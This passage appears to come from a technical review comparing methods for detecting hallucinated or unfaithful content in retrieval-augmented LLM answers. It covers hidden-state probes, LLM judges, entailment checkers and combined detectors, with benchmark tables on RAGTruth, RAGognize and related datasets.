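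The training data, RAGognize, uses Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, so the models could not have learned them in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about these facts. About half the questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the rest came only with similar passages that lacked it. Four Llama and Mistral models wrote 18,492 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported words. One person checked 100 of the answers, and Flash's labels had an F1 of 95% against that person's labels.

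The next table gives AUROC for whole answers. An asterisk means that the detector learned from training data belonging to the same dataset.

| Detector | RAGTruth, questions | RAGognize | HaluEval, questions | HDM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.87 | 0.95* | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Hidden-state probes (Obeso and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| HDM-2 | 0.88* | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.70* | 0.79 |
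| MiniCheck, 7B version | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.92* | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

HDM-2 is a 3-billion-parameter model trained to check answers against both a source and common knowledge, and HDM-Bench is its developers' own test set.

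The two detectors that use hidden states have the highest averages, but part of the ranking reflects which datasets the detectors were trained on. LettuceDetect scores 0.92 on RAGTruth, which it was trained on, but only 0.66 on RAGognize and 0.61 on HDM-Bench, which is hard for every detector, including HDM-2. RAGognizer has the same advantage on RAGognize, its own training dataset. Without that dataset, its lead over Obeso and colleagues' probes almost disappears, with averages of 0.835 and 0.831.

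Lookback Lens, a much simpler method that uses only attention ratios, did as well as RAGognizer when tested on datasets it had been trained on. It scored 0.94 on RAGognize and 0.88 on RAGTruth. RAGognizer's 0.87 on RAGTruth is still more impressive, since RAGognizer had not been trained on that dataset.

Ridder and colleagues also tested what happens when the source conflicts with well-known facts. MiniCheck did best, with an AUROC of 0.954, ahead of RAGognizer at 0.938, the probes at 0.851 and semantic entropy at 0.702. The probes had reached 0.974 when the source agreed with those facts, so they lost 12 points, while MiniCheck lost less than 3. The probes' larger drop makes sense, because Obeso and colleagues trained them to recognise false details rather than departures from a source.

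The study can't show that access to the model that wrote an answer is an advantage, because RAGognizer and Lookback Lens used Qwen3 4B to re-read answers that other models had written. It also can't show that internal signals beat the best post-hoc checkers, because it included no frontier model as a judge and the strongest text-only checkers it tested had at most about 8 billion parameters.

### InterpDetect against GPT-5

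*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did include strong judges. The study calculated ReDeEP's source and knowledge scores in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for answers to questions about company reports. Unfaithful answers had lower source scores on average, and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. A trained classifier combined 341 such scores for each sentence and flagged an answer if it classified any sentence as unfaithful.

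Qwen3-0.6B itself wrote one set of test answers and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the other. The published rates imply 128 unfaithful answers in the first set and 83 in the second, and the counts in the table are based on these totals.

| Detector | Qwen3's answers: caught | False alarms | F1 | GPT-4.1 mini's answers: caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 119 | 35 | 84% | 55 | 5 | 77% |
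| GPT-4.1 | 110 | 34 | 81% | 33 | 2 | 56% |
| Ragas, using GPT-4.1 | 115 | 53 | 78% | 64 | 21 | 76% |
| RefChecker, using GPT-4.1 | 88 | 16 | 76% | 10 | 4 | 21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B as a judge | 26 | 11 | 32% | 26 | 7 | 45% |
| InterpDetect's classifier | 115 | 65 | 75% | 78 | 46 | 75% |

On Qwen3's answers, GPT-5 caught more errors than the classifier and raised about half as many false alarms. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the classifier caught 23 more errors than GPT-5 but raised 41 more false alarms, and their F1 scores were almost the same.

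The comparison is unfair, and most of its faults favour the classifier. LettuceDetect marked the errors in the answers, two language models reviewed them, and Tan and colleagues kept an answer if at least one reviewer agreed with LettuceDetect. No person labelled the answers. The classifier was trained on labels made the same way, so it could score well by repeating LettuceDetect's mistakes, while GPT-5 would lose points for correctly disagreeing. This is a serious concern because LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, not on financial reports, and did badly on unfamiliar data in Ridder and colleagues' tests.

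The judges also had a weak prompt, a short request for one verdict on the whole answer. Prompts of this kind missed most errors in the FACTS tests. GPT-5's main fault on GPT-4.1 mini's answers was low recall (it raised only five false alarms), so a prompt that asked about each sentence might well have helped. RefChecker did poorly because Tan and colleagues counted an answer as unfaithful only if RefChecker found a contradiction, which let all unsupported additions pass.

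Ragas, a competing method, had one advantage in the comparison because its threshold was selected to maximise its F1. The classifier was slow even though it used a small model, taking 42 seconds per answer to calculate its scores on a mid-range graphics card.

As a judge, Qwen3-0.6B caught 26 errors in each set, while the classifier that used its internal scores caught 115 and 78. The comparison is uneven, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled sentences and the judge from none. Rathmayr and colleagues' comparison is uneven in a similar way. They trained their probes but gave the judges a single untested prompt, so they describe the judges' results as a lower bound.

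### The same model in every role

*SIRIN* offers a way to separate the effect of training from that of internal signals. In one of its tests, Qwen3 4B wrote answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The same model then served as a judge, as a source of uncertainty signals and as the basis for trained probes. Training data was available for both approaches. These are the AUROCs:

| | No training on labelled answers | Trained on labelled answers |
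|---|---|---|
| Internal signals | 0.67 (average token entropy) | 0.78 (best probe) |
| Verdict as a judge | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Without training, token entropy was slightly better than the model's own verdict. Training improved the judge far more than it improved the probes, and the trained judge scored 9 points higher than the probes. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.85 without training. The probes used the hidden states of the model that had written the answers, but they scored lower than these two checkers, which used only text. This is strong evidence that access to the writing model does not always give an advantage.

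Training the judge adjusted the model itself, whereas the probes worked on a fixed model. Part of the judge's lead may therefore come from having more parameters to adjust. RAGognizer and the LoRA version of Obeso and colleagues' probes also adjust the model, but neither was in this test.

The gap was smaller in a more practical test. Qwen3.5 35B answered questions using notes stored by three memory systems, which let an assistant recall earlier conversations. A detector then withheld the 20% of answers it rated least faithful.

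| Memory system | Unfaithful answers, no detector | With a probe | With GPT-5.4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 20.2% | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| Mem0 | 35.1% | 25.3% | 23.2% |
| LightMem | 33.1% | 26.1% | 22.1% |

The judge did 1 to 4 points better each time. A company that runs its own model might accept that difference to avoid calling another model for every answer.

Small trained probes can also compete with somewhat larger judges that have had no training for the task. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on Qwen3 models with nine judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The probe that used a 4B model's hidden states and attention statistics had an F1 about two points higher than the best judge's on HaluBench and TRIVIA+, but six points lower on RAGTruth's questions. The two-point leads are small for test sets of this size.

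Any detector trained on labelled answers, whether it uses text or hidden states, can also rely on patterns in their wording and then fail on answers written in another style. On HaluBench, Volodichev and colleagues found that a simple classifier given the words of the answer but not the source reached an AUROC of 0.84. They filtered the data to reduce this effect.

### Where the division breaks down

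Several of these methods belong partly to both categories. LUMINA, for example, can run on a proxy model, which lets it use internal signals after the answer has been generated. Belikova and Rykov therefore list the access a detector needs separately from whether it can run through another model. A fine-tuned judge is similar to a proxy model with a trained probe. Both process the source and answer in a neural network, and they differ mainly in whether the verdict comes from the network's output or from a middle layer.

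A proxy also removes some of the practical obstacles. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 81 for the large LettuceDetect. Leaving one of the six writing models out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Calculating attention statistics used to require storing the complete table of attention weights, which for a long source can take tens of gigabytes for a single layer. Volodichev and colleagues calculate the statistics without storing the table, which slowed an 8B model by 16% on inputs of 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% on inputs of 35,000.

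**Probes can be trained on a judge's verdicts.** Salehmohamed and colleagues had Mistral 7B judge answers by Llama 2 7B, then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Llama's hidden states. The best probe runs without the judge and had an AUROC of 0.86 on 5,000 new answers. But the test labels also seem to come from Mistral, so the 0.86 probably measures agreement with Mistral rather than with people. A probe that reproduced Mistral's verdicts perfectly would then score 1.0 and repeat all of Mistral's mistakes. If the judge tends to rely on its own knowledge over the source, the probe can learn that tendency too. RAGognizer's detector may similarly have learned Gemini's errors.

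**Combined detectors** can use signals that fail on different answers. Rathmayr and colleagues took a weighted average of their probe's score and LettuceDetect's, with 45% of the weight on LettuceDetect. On RAGTruth, the combination had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.89 for the best probe and 0.86 for LettuceDetect. LettuceDetect was slightly better than the probe on descriptions of data (0.90 against 0.88) but much worse on summaries (0.75 against 0.84). On GPT-4's answers, the combination had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.81 for the probe and 0.77 for LettuceDetect.

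The exact weight made little difference, but the method of combining the scores mattered. Using the probe only when LettuceDetect was uncertain improved AUROC over LettuceDetect alone but lowered F1, because no single threshold suited the mixture of scores from two detectors. Even the averaged score needs a new threshold when errors are rare. At the default of 0.5, its F1 was below 60% on the answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 10% of which were unfaithful.

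Both parts of that combination work on finished text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) mixes after-the-fact checks and generation signals more fully, using text features, entailment scores and token probabilities to locate errors word by word.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, combined two generation signals, token probabilities and disagreement among repeated answers, without checking the source. Depending on the dataset, all of a model's repeated answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions it got wrong, which makes ordinary semantic entropy zero. Token uncertainty was usually higher for these errors than for correct answers, but 21% to 56% of them had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer, so neither signal could identify them.

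### Access, timing, cost and blind spots

The table sets the main methods side by side. None of them can detect an error in the source itself.

| Method | Access needed | When it works | Cost | Detects best | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and embedding similarity | Source and answer | After the answer | Very low | Answers about something else | Swapped digits, negation |
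| Entailment models and trained checkers | Source and answer | After each sentence or the whole answer | Low | Errors like those in their training data | Evidence in several places, arithmetic, errors in unfamiliar kinds of text |
| LLM judges | Source and answer | After each sentence or the whole answer | One or more model calls | Errors that take reasoning or scattered evidence to find | Additions the judge believes to be true, small errors when it gives only one verdict per answer |
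| Token probability and entropy | Token probabilities | With each token | Almost none | Guesses | Confident errors |
| SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy | Ability to run the model again | After several more answers | 5 to 20 extra answers | Guesses that change from one attempt to the next | Errors the model repeats |
| Source-use scores (Lookback Lens, ReDeEP, LUMINA) | Model weights, or a proxy | While the model writes, or on re-reading | From almost nothing to two extra readings | Statements that don't depend on the source | Misreadings of the source |
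| Hidden-state probes | Model weights, or a proxy, and labelled answers | With each token, or on re-reading | A few milliseconds, or one extra reading | Errors like those in their training data | Errors in unfamiliar kinds of text, errors the labeller missed |
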